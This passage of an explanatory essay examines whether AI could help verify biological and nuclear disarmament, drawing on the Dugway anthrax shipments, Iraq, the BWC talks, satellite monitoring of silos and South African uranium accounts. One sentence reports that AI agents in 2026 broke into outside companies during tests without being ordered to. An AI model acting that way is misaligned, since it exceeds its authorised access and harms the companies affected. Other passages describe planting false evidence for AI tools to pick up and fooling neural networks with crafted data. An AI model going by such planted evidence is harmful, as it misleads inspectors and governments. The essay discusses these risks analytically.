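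Unlike a research laboratory, a disarmament plant doesn't need the batch afterwards, so it can treat it again. If the second treatment works as well as the first and fails independently of it, the chance that any spore survives both is about one in 10 million. But if the survivors were in a clump or a corner that the heat didn't reach, a second round of heat may miss them again, much as a second search with the same sensor misses the same plastic mines. Following heat with a chemical would be safer than heating twice.

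Because sampling is such weak evidence, laboratories also test the process itself. They put strips carrying a known number of harmless but tough spores in the places that are hardest to treat, then check whether any spores grow. If each strip carries a million spores, the laboratory would need about 300 strips, or 300 million spores, with no survivors to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one spore in 100 million survives the process.

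Automation could improve this part of the work. A machine can place hundreds of strips in the same positions every time, log the temperature or radiation dose throughout the load, and keep the door locked until the treatment has finished. It also keeps people away from the material. An inspector could check the log against the strips and compare both with samples taken before treatment.

The earlier samples matter because tests on treated waste are hard to interpret. A DNA test can often identify the organism, but it detects dead cells as well as live ones. Culturing a sample detects only live cells, so if nothing grows, the waste might have contained a weapons agent that the treatment killed, or only something harmless.

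### Live anthrax from Dugway

In 2015 the US Army found out that its laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been making this kind of mistake for years. The laboratory used gamma radiation to kill anthrax spores, then sent them to other laboratories for work such as testing detectors. In May a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2016 that Dugway had sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

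Dugway had tested its batches before shipping them. When officials retested 33 of the supposedly dead batches in 2015, live anthrax grew from 17. In July, a Defense Department review committee reported that it could find no single cause. The department's laboratories used different radiation doses and tested different amounts of each batch, and scientists did not know enough about killing anthrax spores with radiation to say which procedure was right. GAO found 21 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which American laboratories had failed to kill a dangerous organism completely, and said the true number was unknown.

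A robot that followed the procedure more carefully would not have prevented this, because the procedure itself was inadequate. But the robot's records might have exposed the problem sooner by making it possible to compare doses and test results across years of batches, which software could do well.

The staff at Dugway wanted their samples to be dead. An inspector whose host secretly wanted to keep live material would have to be more reliable than they were, and would also have to worry about vials that never reached the machine.

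### Iraq's secret destruction

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons under international supervision. Iraq told inspectors it had none. Years later, it said it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present.

The inspectors learned from trade records that foreign suppliers had sold Iraq tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In 1995 Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. That July Iraq admitted making biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in August, it also admitted putting them into bombs and missile warheads.

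Iraq then had to prove what it had done four years earlier. It said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax, treated it with chemicals and poured it onto the ground, but it had little paperwork to support this. In early 2003 it dug up a site where it said it had destroyed 157 bombs, and by March it had found fragments and eight complete bombs. It also offered to measure how much anthrax it had poured out at its dump site. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that even if the measurement worked, someone would still have to establish how much anthrax Iraq had made.

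His staff presumed that about 10,000 litres had escaped destruction and might still exist. Doubts like these became part of the American and British case for invading Iraq that month. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no such stock. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining bulk agent in 1991 or 1992, though it lacked the evidence to show that the destruction was complete. The group later found that Iraqi scientists had dumped some anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and been too frightened to say so. A true account might have resolved some of the doubts, but the people who could give it had a reason to lie that was unrelated to keeping weapons.

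An automated plant with sealed cameras and samples taken from every batch would have given inspectors far better evidence. But Iraq destroyed the weapons in secret to hide that it had ever had them, and a recording would have been evidence that they existed. Later software could not have recovered measurements that nobody took. AI could have been more useful in finding the clue about the growth medium, since people are slow at comparing millions of trade records with what hospitals need.

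The United States still has a complaint of this kind against China. The Washington Times (2025) reports the State Department's view that nobody verified the dismantling of a Chinese weapons programme that ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. China denies having had such a programme. Almost 40 years later, there may be little left to inspect even if China agreed.

### Trump's promise and what followed

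On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and resisted verification for most of the time since. American officials said at the time of the rejection that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk.

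The fullest account of the proposal is The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years. He timed the proposal at less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan for it, and the American delegation submitted no working paper on it to the talks that December.

The State Department did hold a lunchtime event for delegates in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), published on the website of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control. According to The Trench, he suggested that AI could:

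- help states fill in and improve the reports they exchange to build confidence;
- flag research that might be a problem;
- monitor supply chains, detect biological incidents early and help trace who caused them;
- screen orders for synthetic DNA.

These are all ways to monitor activity and process information, and none would destroy anything. Several would be tools for a country to use at home. In his last paragraph, DiNanno said that verification needed "new thinking", but he did not link it to AI.

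Supply-chain monitoring has the most obvious connection to disarmament, given how inspectors used Iraq's purchases of growth medium. But those inspectors had a Security Council mandate, and governments gave them information about sales. The convention provides no such access. Monitoring every country's laboratory purchases would also produce many false alarms, since most buyers would be hospitals, universities and drug companies.

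AI could help with the confidence-building reports sooner. It could translate them, compare them with earlier reports and published research, and flag any laboratory that had dropped off the list. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can't create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but could strengthen trust by improving how they collect, compare and interpret information. This seems right, though a state that omits a secret programme from its report would probably keep it out of its published research too.

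At the Geneva event, a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how to ensure that AI worked for verification and how to keep people from losing confidence in it. Zanders writes that the speakers avoided the questions. An Energy Department adviser did say that new tools would keep arriving and that someone would have to keep them trustworthy. This would be a serious burden for a treaty, because members who had agreed to trust one model would have to agree again on whether to trust its replacement.

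Other governments said little in public. Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel. American diplomats briefed several countries shortly before the December talks. One attendee told Zanders that the initiative would keep people busy for a couple of years but had no substance or concrete vision.

### The talks in Geneva

The convention's members were already discussing verification when Trump spoke. In 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the rule that the group must adopt its report by consensus, so any member can block it.

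The group had hoped to finish in December 2025 but ran out of time. Russian procedural objections then cut that month's annual meeting of members from three days to one (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025). The meeting took place on the same day as the American event. Russia had praised the idea of an American verification system but was also preventing the members from discussing anything of substance.

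In February 2026 there was clear consensus that the next Review Conference should set up another working group, this one on compliance and verification, but delegates disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted to limit it to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to get rid of existing ones. Many others wanted a wider scope, partly because other articles also contain prohibitions. Delegates also disagreed about whether every verification measure had to be legally binding. Some said no effective system could be voluntary, while others thought voluntary measures could support a binding core.

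CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how the talks continued in August. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification to treat all members equally. A Dutch diplomat led private talks on the issue and found a compromise based on the wording of Article I. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed on almost all the points about what the verification group might discuss. They had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93.5 percent of the whole report.

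The report is further from completion than that percentage suggests. Delegates accept each paragraph provisionally, and none of it binds anyone unless they later accept the whole document. The disputes they had put off included trade sanctions and whether future bodies would need consensus to act. Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions, and says the vast majority broadly supported the draft. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

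The AI system hardly appears in this record. Guthrie's reports on the February and August sessions describe American positions on funding, the choice of experts and the scope of verification, but no American proposal for an AI system. When the August session opened, the only working paper was one from Iran about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

The working group's tenth session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, so as of early December it has no result. The group's report will go to the Tenth Review Conference, or to an earlier special conference if members ask for one, according to UNODA's *BWC Meetings*. The Review Conference is due in 2027, and members are supposed to choose its dates at their annual meeting on 14 to 16 December.

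Even if all of this goes well, the conference would create a group to discuss verification, and that group would have to negotiate the measures. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wants the conference to be able to put some of the working group's decisions into effect immediately. He warned that those decisions might otherwise have to wait for the following conference in 2032.

### An opening or an empty promise

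Fluegel makes the best case for taking Trump's promise seriously, and it does not depend on the AI working. He says nobody sees how AI alone could fill the gap in the convention. But he argues that because the United States stopped the 2001 protocol, other members should use the opportunity when its president publicly calls for verification, and worry about the technical details later. Since Trump likes AI and likes to make deals, members could offer him something he would want, such as a chance to export American AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and treaty reporting. This could also help meet those countries' old demand for more scientific cooperation.

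Zanders thinks there was too little in the speech to build on. He notes that Trump read the passage on verification from his script and then improvised about AI in general, which suggested to him that the president had no particular system in mind. He was also unimpressed that the government chose a side event to explain the proposal. He could recall only three earlier occasions, in 2001, 2009 and 2011, when the United States had sent officials this senior to the convention's meetings, and each time they spoke in the meeting itself. Guthrie, who was also in Geneva, took DiNanno's attendance as a sign of how much political attention the subject was getting, although he agreed that the event left many aspects unresolved.

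So far, events have supported Zanders more than Fluegel. Fluegel wrote in early December 2025 that the chance was already slipping away because nothing had followed the speech. In 2026 the American delegation focused on narrowing the scope of verification and questioning whether it should be binding. But it accepted that a new group should discuss verification, which Fluegel could reasonably call progress after more than 20 years of resistance.

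His suggestion about exports has another problem, which is that the more the system depends on American software, the less reason Russia, China or Iran would have to trust its findings about them. The software's origin matters little when it helps a small health ministry fill in a form. But if it were used to accuse a government of making weapons, it would need the kind of checks that rivals demand for a warhead detector, and no one yet knows how to check a large AI model that thoroughly.

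### False evidence planted in advance

Without inspectors on site, an AI system would have to rely heavily on open sources such as scientific papers, news reports, company websites and social media. Someone who knew this could plant false evidence in those sources.

*Evidence Poisoning*, an essay by the open-source investigation specialist Nico Dekens, describes how fabricated or misleading material spreads across the web until investigators mistake it for evidence. Zanders republished the essay on The Trench, where an introduction applies the problem to chemical and biological weapons. According to the introduction, people have often planted material years before an incident to make a later claim about the incident seem plausible.

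The usual defence against a false report is to look for other sources that confirm it. Suppose five sources say a laboratory is making weapons, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 5 if four of them copied the fifth. Dekens lists several ways one source can look like many. For example, a website may rewrite an anonymous post as news, and other sites may then translate the article and drop the doubts it contained.

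AI systems can make this worse. They may summarise all five sources in one confident paragraph that hides where the claim came from, and someone may then cite the summary as a sixth source. Dekens also warns that people can write false material for search engines and AI tools to pick up. His examples are invented, so they show how the deception would work but not how often it happens. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, by staff of the human rights group WITNESS, warns that AI has made fabrication easier and detection harder.

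Dekens recommends finding the earliest version of a claim, mapping who copied whom, and stating confidence separately for each part of a finding. An analyst might be fairly sure where someone filmed a video but unsure when. Software could help trace the copies. He would treat an AI system's answer only as a lead that a person must check.

Checking a lead about biological weapons properly would usually require visiting the laboratory, but the convention gives nobody the right to do that. A member can complain to the Security Council under Article VI and ask it to investigate. Russia tried this in 2022 with its claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, which Fluegel describes as the subject of years of Russian disinformation. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. An AI system that searched the web for suspicious laboratories today would find many pages repeating those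 claims.

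## Can AI show that nothing was kept back?

Nuclear weapons are harder to hide than a flask of bacteria, because they need guarded stores and heavy vehicles. But it is still hard to verify completeness, meaning that a host has declared everything it has, because the host can prove that a warhead exists by producing it but can't produce anything to prove that there are no others. Each hidden warhead also matters more as arsenals shrink.

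Baker found that the strongest verification systems so far have had no known major failures, but a programme that nobody discovered would not appear in the record. An earlier IAEA system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, as in Iraq before 1991. When the IAEA looks for secret sites, it depends partly on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give it. AI could help the agency find more leads of its own.

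### How many inspections are enough?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly over how many on-site inspections a comprehensive nuclear test ban should allow each year, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which the inspections were meant to check.

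New START's negotiators later settled on 18 inspections a year. Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists call that number "neither sacred nor immutable" in *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025).

Suppose a host has 200 military sites, two of them hide weapons, and inspectors visit 30 at random. The chance that they miss both is 170/200 × 169/199, or about 72 percent, so they have about a 28 percent chance of finding at least one. With 18 visits, the chance would be 17 percent. To reach 95 percent, they would have to visit 155 of the 200 sites.

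A 28 percent chance of being caught may still deter a government that has a lot to lose. If inspectors drew a new random sample of 30 each year, the chance of catching the host within three years would be about 62 percent.

AI could improve these odds by narrowing down where inspectors look. If software correctly ruled out 140 of the sites, and inspectors chose their 30 from the remaining 60, they would have about a 75 percent chance of finding at least one hidden store. But if it wrongly ruled out the two sites with weapons, the chance would fall to zero, which is worse than choosing at random. A host that knew what the software looked for would hide weapons at sites it would rule out, so inspectors would be wise to choose some sites at random.

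These odds assume that the hidden weapons are at one of the 200 listed sites. If the host keeps them anywhere else, visiting all 200 will not find them.

### Opening silo doors for a satellite

Since New START expired, no treaty has allowed American and Russian inspectors to visit each other's nuclear bases. Morić and Korda wrote their report in the treaty's last months, suggesting how the two countries could keep its limits without such visits. Under earlier treaties, each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence, known as "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other side's. Morić and Korda propose "cooperative technical means", in which each country helps the other's satellites observe it.

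The two countries would go back to exchanging data on their weapons and notifying each other of changes, under either a treaty or an informal understanding. The 1979 SALT II agreement is a precedent. The US Senate never ratified it, but both sides observed it until 1986 without on-site inspections.

Satellite images are useful for finding new missile silos. The United States dug out about 40,000 cubic feet of earth for each Minuteman missile silo, leaving a large heap beside the hole. In 2021, independent analysts using satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Analysts can also use these images to count submarines in port and bombers on the ground, and to watch the few factories that build them.

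It is harder to see whether a silo holds a missile. Under the proposal, the inspector would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed over. Commercial satellite images may not show enough detail. Morić and Korda could not tell from one such image of a submarine with its hatches open whether five bumps were missile canisters or seals to keep out water. Each pixel in these images covers about 30 centimetres. American spy satellites can capture details of 10 centimetres or smaller, as outsiders learned in 2019 when President Trump posted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch.

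A host could try to fool even those satellites with an inflatable missile, or with a cover that made a full silo look empty. A cooperative host could light the inside of the silo, paint the missile in distinctive colours and put radar reflectors in empty silos. Reloading a silo unseen would be difficult. A Sandia study estimated that loading one large type of Russian missile takes about 12 hours and needs special vehicles, so satellites that passed more often than that should catch the work in progress.

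AI's role is clearest at air bases. Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, and software can detect the aircraft in their images, sort them by type and count them. When the sky cleared, the system would direct an optical satellite to read a code painted on each bomber. Without the codes, an analyst would have to tell a nuclear-capable B-52 from a conventional one by a fin about 30 centimetres long, or one pixel in a commercial image. But the codes help only with aircraft that the host has chosen to mark.

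### Counting warheads from orbit

New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile by looking at its front end. A cover hid the details but showed a bump for each re-entry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. Morić and Korda propose that the host country uncover the cones while a satellite passes overhead. The satellite's images could show how many cones there were, but not whether a cone held a nuclear warhead or was a decoy.

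They argue that this matters little under a treaty that limits numbers, because a host that passed off a decoy as a warhead would use up part of its own allowance. The count would therefore give the maximum number of warheads on that missile. They make an exception for a warhead that the host plans to dismantle. This exception is decisive for disarmament, because the host could hand over the decoy and keep the real warhead. Satellites could help enforce a limit on deployed weapons, but someone would still have to measure each warhead before a machine destroyed it.

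New START never let inspectors look inside warhead stores. It also left out shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. Morić and Korda propose monitoring the stores from space by comparing radar images from different days. A radar satellite records both the strength of the returning signal and its phase, which depends on the distance to the ground. If the phase pattern has changed between two passes, something has disturbed the surface. The method can reveal tyre tracks that are invisible in an ordinary photograph.

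The host could make such changes easier to see by covering its access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them. A truck would shift the chains, but wind would not. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would force anyone removing a weapon to bring in heavy equipment first. Software would compare the images and alert an analyst to anything unusual.

A disturbed chain shows that a vehicle passed, but not what it was carrying. Current satellites don't watch any one place continuously, so they would miss most convoys. Morić and Korda accept that a host could hide a few weapons, but argue that a hidden stockpile would need many warheads to have military value, and that satellites can recognise the fences and bunkers needed to store them safely. This argument is reasonable while each side has more than a thousand warheads, but much weaker as arsenals approach zero, because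 a handful of warheads would then be valuable and could fit inside an ordinary military base that already has fences and guards.

### Why its authors call it an interim plan

Morić and Korda chose satellites mainly because Russia opposes intrusive inspections. They describe the scheme as an interim step that they hope will eventually lead back to on-site inspections. They say it could provide as much transparency as New START, but elsewhere they expect it to be less likely to catch cheating at first and to improve as observers learn what normal activity looks like. The more cautious estimate is more plausible. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) similarly suggest that remote monitoring could complement inspections and make them less intrusive.

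The best evidence for the plan is that in January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not far exceeded the treaty's limits. But the department could also draw on spies and intercepted communications, so its judgement does not show what satellites alone could establish.

The plan also needs a good deal of cooperation, because the two sides would have to negotiate which silo doors to open, when to open them and what to paint on the bombers. They could exchange promises without negotiating. When President Putin offered in 2025 to keep to New START's limits for another year, his foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said no negotiations were necessary and Washington only had to state that it would not exceed them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*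 (2026).

### A thousand alerts for ten violations

Software that watches a whole country has to examine a huge number of images, nearly all of which show no violation. Suppose it examines 100,000 images, ten of which show a violation, and correctly classifies 99 percent of the images with violations and 99 percent of those without. It will flag about ten real violations and about 1,000 images that show none, so only about 1 alert in 100 will be real.

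The software would still save a lot of work. At half an hour each, one analyst could check all the alerts in about three months, whereas checking all 100,000 images would take more than 25 years. The software would have roughly a 10 percent chance of having missed at least one of the ten violations.

Inspectors can learn almost nothing from the number of alerts about whether the host is cheating. An honest host would set off about 1,000 alerts and a cheating one about 1,010, but chance alone would typically move the total by about 30, so someone has to look at the images behind the alerts.

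A second sensor would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If it were also right 99 percent of the time and checked the 1,010 alerts, about 20 would remain, half of them real. But a farm shed that looks like a missile garage in an optical image may look like one on radar too.

Even 99 percent may be optimistic, because software has few examples to learn from. Only about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, described an experiment in which analysts searched satellite heat images for signs of weapons work. It said the visual signs vary between facilities and that states hide them. At the time, there was no automatic way to tell whether a site was making weapons. Image software has since become much better, but it still has few confirmed weapons plants to learn from, and it cannot learn from those nobody has found.

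The choice of training examples can also bias the results. Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists studies how biased training data might affect software's interpretation of information about strategic weapons. For instance, a model trained mostly on American and Russian bases might flag an ordinary Chinese one as suspicious.

The accused government will also want to know why the software flagged its site. In an essay marking 80 years since Hiroshima, the Stimson Center, an American think tank, warns that the "black box" nature of AI makes its influence hard to trace and creates new opportunities for evasion and falsification. A score of 0.97 that nobody can explain gives a diplomat far less to argue about than a photograph of a crane beside a silo. It would be sensible to use the software only to choose which images people examine, and to base any accusation on the images themselves.

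A government can publish commercial satellite images without revealing what its spy satellites can see. But the accused can say that the images are fake, and AI has made that claim more plausible. Matching images from several satellite companies would be harder to dismiss, unless they all came from one planted source.

### How South Africa accounted for its uranium

Satellites show what a state is doing now, but the state may have made its hidden weapons decades ago. Inspectors can approach this problem by working out how much bomb material the state has ever produced and checking whether it can account for all of it.

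In the 1990s the IAEA checked whether South Africa had kept back any nuclear material. South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then secretly dismantled them before it joined the NPT in July 1991. That September the agency's members asked it to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear material was complete, according to *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). Its team started work in November, before South Africa had publicly admitted to having built bombs. President F. W. de Klerk announced them on 24 March 1993, and the IAEA then added nuclear weapons experts to the team.

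Von Baeckmann and colleagues describe how the inspectors examined operating and accounting records from the years when the plants were running, and determined the type and quantity of the material that remained. The inspectors needed a lot of help from South Africa to get into closed plants and find old records.

A simplified example shows why operating records matter. One hundred tonnes of natural uranium contain about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. An enrichment plant puts some of this into its product and leaves the rest in its waste. If the waste is 0.30 percent uranium-235, about 410 kilograms went into the product; if it is 0.35 percent, about 360 kilograms did. A host that recorded 0.35 percent when the true figure was 0.30 could therefore hide about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for two bombs by the IAEA's rough figure of 25 kilograms each.

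To catch this, inspectors can compare the plant's daily logs with its electricity use and uranium deliveries. They can also measure the waste again if the host still has it.

Robert Kelley, who took part in the South African inspections, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that accounting for the nuclear material was complicated but well within the IAEA's abilities, while verifying how South Africa had built and destroyed the weapons was not. By the time the inspectors arrived, South Africa had also destroyed most of the records. *South Africa* (2023), an archived note written during the inspections, records the country's statement that these included drawings and computer software. Destroying the drawings kept them from spreading, but it also removed evidence that could have supported South Africa's account. Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament is to destroy no evidence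 until inspectors have analysed it thoroughly.

South Africa's willingness to cooperate made up for some of the missing evidence. Kelley says South Africa saw disclosure as in its own interest, and a few specialists could settle the questions about weapons through cooperative visits. Iraq required a huge operation backed by the Security Council. Other governments trusted South Africa enough to let it keep its highly enriched uranium under ordinary IAEA inspection. Libya, which gave up its programme about a decade later, had to hand over even a storage cylinder of uranium compound.

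Some people still doubted South Africa's account. In early 1995 British television journalists alleged that it had built 16 bombs instead of six, and that right-wing groups had up to ten of them, according to *Rightwing goes nuclear* (Taljaard, 1995). No such bombs have been found in the three decades since.

Production records can be used to test a claim like this. Ten more bombs would have needed about 250 kilograms of uranium-235, by the IAEA's figure. The plant in the example above extracted about 4.1 kilograms from each tonne of natural uranium, so it would have needed about 60 extra tonnes. Anyone making the allegation would have to explain where that uranium came from and how the plant processed it without leaving a trace in the records.

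Even good evidence may not settle the matter politically. Kelley writes that by 2003 the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had any nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

### Would AI help the inspectors or the forgers?

AI could have saved the team in South Africa a lot of time. Software can transcribe and translate old logbooks and compare thousands of daily entries. It could flag a week when the plant used full power but recorded hardly any output. The IAEA increasingly uses AI to analyse data from its surveillance systems, according to the Stimson Center. Old production records would be harder to analyse, because there is often no second record to check them against.

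AI could also help a forger. To hide 50 kilograms of uranium-235 over ten years, a forger would have to change the daily figures by an average of only about 14 grams. A forger working by hand would have to rewrite thousands of pages so that the logs, accounts and electricity bills still matched, and people make mistakes in such work. A language model could help produce consistent records, including realistic smudges and rounding errors.

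If the host had a copy of the inspectors' software, it could also run its false records through the program, correct whatever was flagged and repeat this until nothing looked wrong. But the host has a fair reason to want a copy, since it would otherwise have to accept accusations based on a program it had never examined. The inspectors could let it examine the general method while keeping some of their tests secret, much as Vavrek and colleagues proposed for radiation detectors.

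Evidence outside the host's files would be more reliable. A foreign supplier may have kept its own sales records, and the material itself is harder to falsify than a document. Waste from an enrichment plant can show how the plant ran. In some reactors, neutrons leave lasting changes in the graphite, which specialists can use to estimate how much plutonium the reactor made. They call this kind of reconstruction nuclear archaeology. Kelley considers inspectors with industrial experience necessary. Such inspectors may also notice when a logbook is too tidy for a plant that often broke down.

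A state that might disarm one day could make its records more credible by calculating a hash of its production archive now, as the Hash Box does for photographs, and giving the hash to other governments without showing them the records. If it opened the archive 20 years later, inspectors could confirm that nobody had changed a page since the state hashed it. The hash would not expose entries that were already false, but the state would have had to falsify them before it knew what other evidence the inspectors would find.

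## What can go wrong when software takes an irreversible step?

An analyst loses half an hour when software wrongly flags a satellite image, but nobody can put a pit back together after software sends it to the cutting machine by mistake. A state could repair some other failures in a dismantlement plant, and it helps to know which ones.

### What a state could repair

The machine might destroy something it should have kept. It could misread a container number and cut up a warhead that the treaty allowed its owner to keep. A state with a pit factory could build another, though this might take years. If the machine destroyed a reference warhead, inspectors would have to fetch and confirm a new one before they could compare anything else. Losing evidence is worse, because nobody can remake an original record. Inspectors in South Africa arrived to find most of the weapons records gone.

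Passing a fake warhead as real does no physical damage, and the real warhead still exists, so in theory inspectors could correct the mistake by finding it. But when the machine cuts up the fake, it destroys the best evidence that it was fake.

A release of dangerous material is much harder to put right. In January 1966 an American bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bomber's hydrogen bombs went off on the ground and scattered plutonium over the fields. American crews shipped about 1,400 tonnes of soil and plants to the United States, yet some of the land is still contaminated. An accident at Pantex should do less harm, because staff take warheads apart in thick-walled cells with gravel roofs that would trap most of the plutonium. If bacteria escaped, a clean-up crew could never be sure it had removed them all, because any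 left behind can multiply.

If the machine stops halfway, people can usually finish the job, as they did at Pueblo when the sensors corroded. Stopping just after the hydrogen treatment that Kelley describes would be more dangerous, because it would leave loose plutonium powder next to live explosive. Engineers can reduce this risk by designing each step to end with something that is safe to leave for months, such as a sealed box. When a fault occurs, it is therefore sometimes safer for the machine to finish its current step than to make an emergency stop.

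One side might also take control of the machine. Engineers could restart it if that side only switched it off, but if that side used it to destroy the other's warheads while passing off its own fakes as real, the victim might need years to recover. The machine might also do such harm without an attacker, since AI agents in 2026 broke into outside companies during tests without orders to do so. A captured inspection machine could also be dangerous in itself. Bolat and Saimova (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Emerging Technologies*, note that export controls treat a drone as a possible carrier of weapons of mass destruction if it can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Some long-range drones that could do inspection work meet that threshold.

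### How sure should the machine be?

Before destroying an item, the machine can go ahead or wait, and either choice may be a mistake. Suppose a needless delay does 1 unit of harm, a wrong destruction does 49, and *p* is the probability that the machine has the right item. If it goes ahead, the expected harm is 49 × (1 − *p*). If it waits, the expected harm is 1 × *p*, because waiting is a mistake only when the item was the right one. The two are equal when *p* is 0.98, so the machine should go ahead only when *p* is higher than that. In general, the threshold is the harm from a wrong destruction divided by the sum of the harms from a wrong destruction and a needless delay.

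A machine that destroyed 1,000 items at exactly 98 percent confidence would be wrong about 20 times. If each mistake is counted as 49 times as harmful as a needless delay, those 20 mistakes would do as much harm as needlessly delaying the other 980 items (20 × 49 = 980).

The ratio of 49 is only an example, and two governments would probably disagree about it. A host that feared losing good warheads might choose 999, which requires 99.9 percent confidence, while an inspector who feared endless delay might choose 9, which requires 90 percent. The ratio should also be lower for steps that are easy to undo, such as removing a battery, which technicians can easily replace.

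The rule works only if the machine's stated confidence is accurate. When its stated confidence is 99 percent, it should be right about 99 times in 100. If it is right only 95 times in 100, going ahead has an expected loss of 2.45 units and waiting only 0.95, so the machine will go ahead when it should wait. Engineers can test the machine on items for which they already know the right answer, but they would need 149 correct results in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it is right at least 98 percent of the time.

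Such a test gives little evidence of how the machine will handle items designed to deceive it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that false data can make a neural network misidentify something with high confidence. A high confidence score therefore does not protect against a host that has worked out how to produce one.

The best choice is often to measure again. Suppose the machine calculates a 95 percent probability that it has the right item, or odds of 19 to 1. A second test passes 95 percent of right items and only 5 percent of wrong ones. If the item passes, the odds rise to 361 to 1, or about 99.7 percent, well above the threshold. As with repeated searches for mines, this holds only if the two tests' errors are independent.

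### Why neither side should get far ahead

A machine could make the right decision about every warhead and still cause a crisis by disarming one side faster than the other. Suppose two states have 1,000 warheads each and destroy them in batches of 50. If neither starts a new batch until inspectors have confirmed that both have finished the last one, their arsenals never differ by more than 50 warheads.

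Without that rule, a fault might stop one state's plant after four batches while the other state's plant carried on. After 18 batches, the second state would have 100 warheads left and the first would still have 800.

The danger is a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Horowitz and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's test, under which a nuclear balance is stable only if neither side could strike first and destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

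A crude calculation shows how the fault would affect the balance. It assumes that each warhead sits at its own known location and that one attacking warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying it. The state with 800 warheads could aim three at each of the other's 100. Each target would have a 0.8 percent chance of surviving, so on average fewer than one would be left, and the attacker would still have 500. With matched batches, the worst case at that stage would be 800 against 750. An attacker that aimed one warhead at each of the 750 would leave about 150 intact and have only 50 of its own left.

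Real arsenals are more complicated, because submarines at sea are hard to find and one missile may carry several warheads, so equal totals are not enough to keep both countries secure. If scheduling software started with one country's submarine warheads because they were easiest to transport, the totals would still match, but that country's remaining weapons would be much easier to attack. The treaty would have to specify which weapons belonged in each batch.

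A state that fell behind might also turn to risky automation. Horowitz and colleagues argue that such automation looks more attractive the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, who has held senior arms control posts in the US government, describes Perimeter, a Soviet system apparently meant to launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes and contact with the General Staff was lost. If a fault in a dismantlement plant left a state with 100 warheads facing a rival with 800, that state might want a similar system, which would make an accidental war more likely.

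A gap of 50 warheads also matters more as the arsenals shrink. It is 5 percent of 1,000 warheads, half of 100, and, at the last batch, all the warheads that remain. One solution is to make each batch a tenth of what remains, which keeps the gap to about 10 percent. Going from 1,000 warheads to 10 would then take about 44 batches. If each batch took two months to destroy and confirm, the reductions would take more than seven years.

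The START I treaty of 1991 matched the two sides' reductions more loosely. It set intermediate ceilings for both sides after three and five years, and final ceilings after seven. Neither side had to wait for the other between those dates.

Matching limits only the gap that inspectors can see. If one in ten of a state's items is a fake that passes the test, after 18 batches that state will have 190 warheads and its honest rival will have 100. The rule also gives each side an easy way to stall. A state that regrets the treaty can report a broken machine, and its rival may not be able to tell whether the fault is real.

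### The person at the approve button

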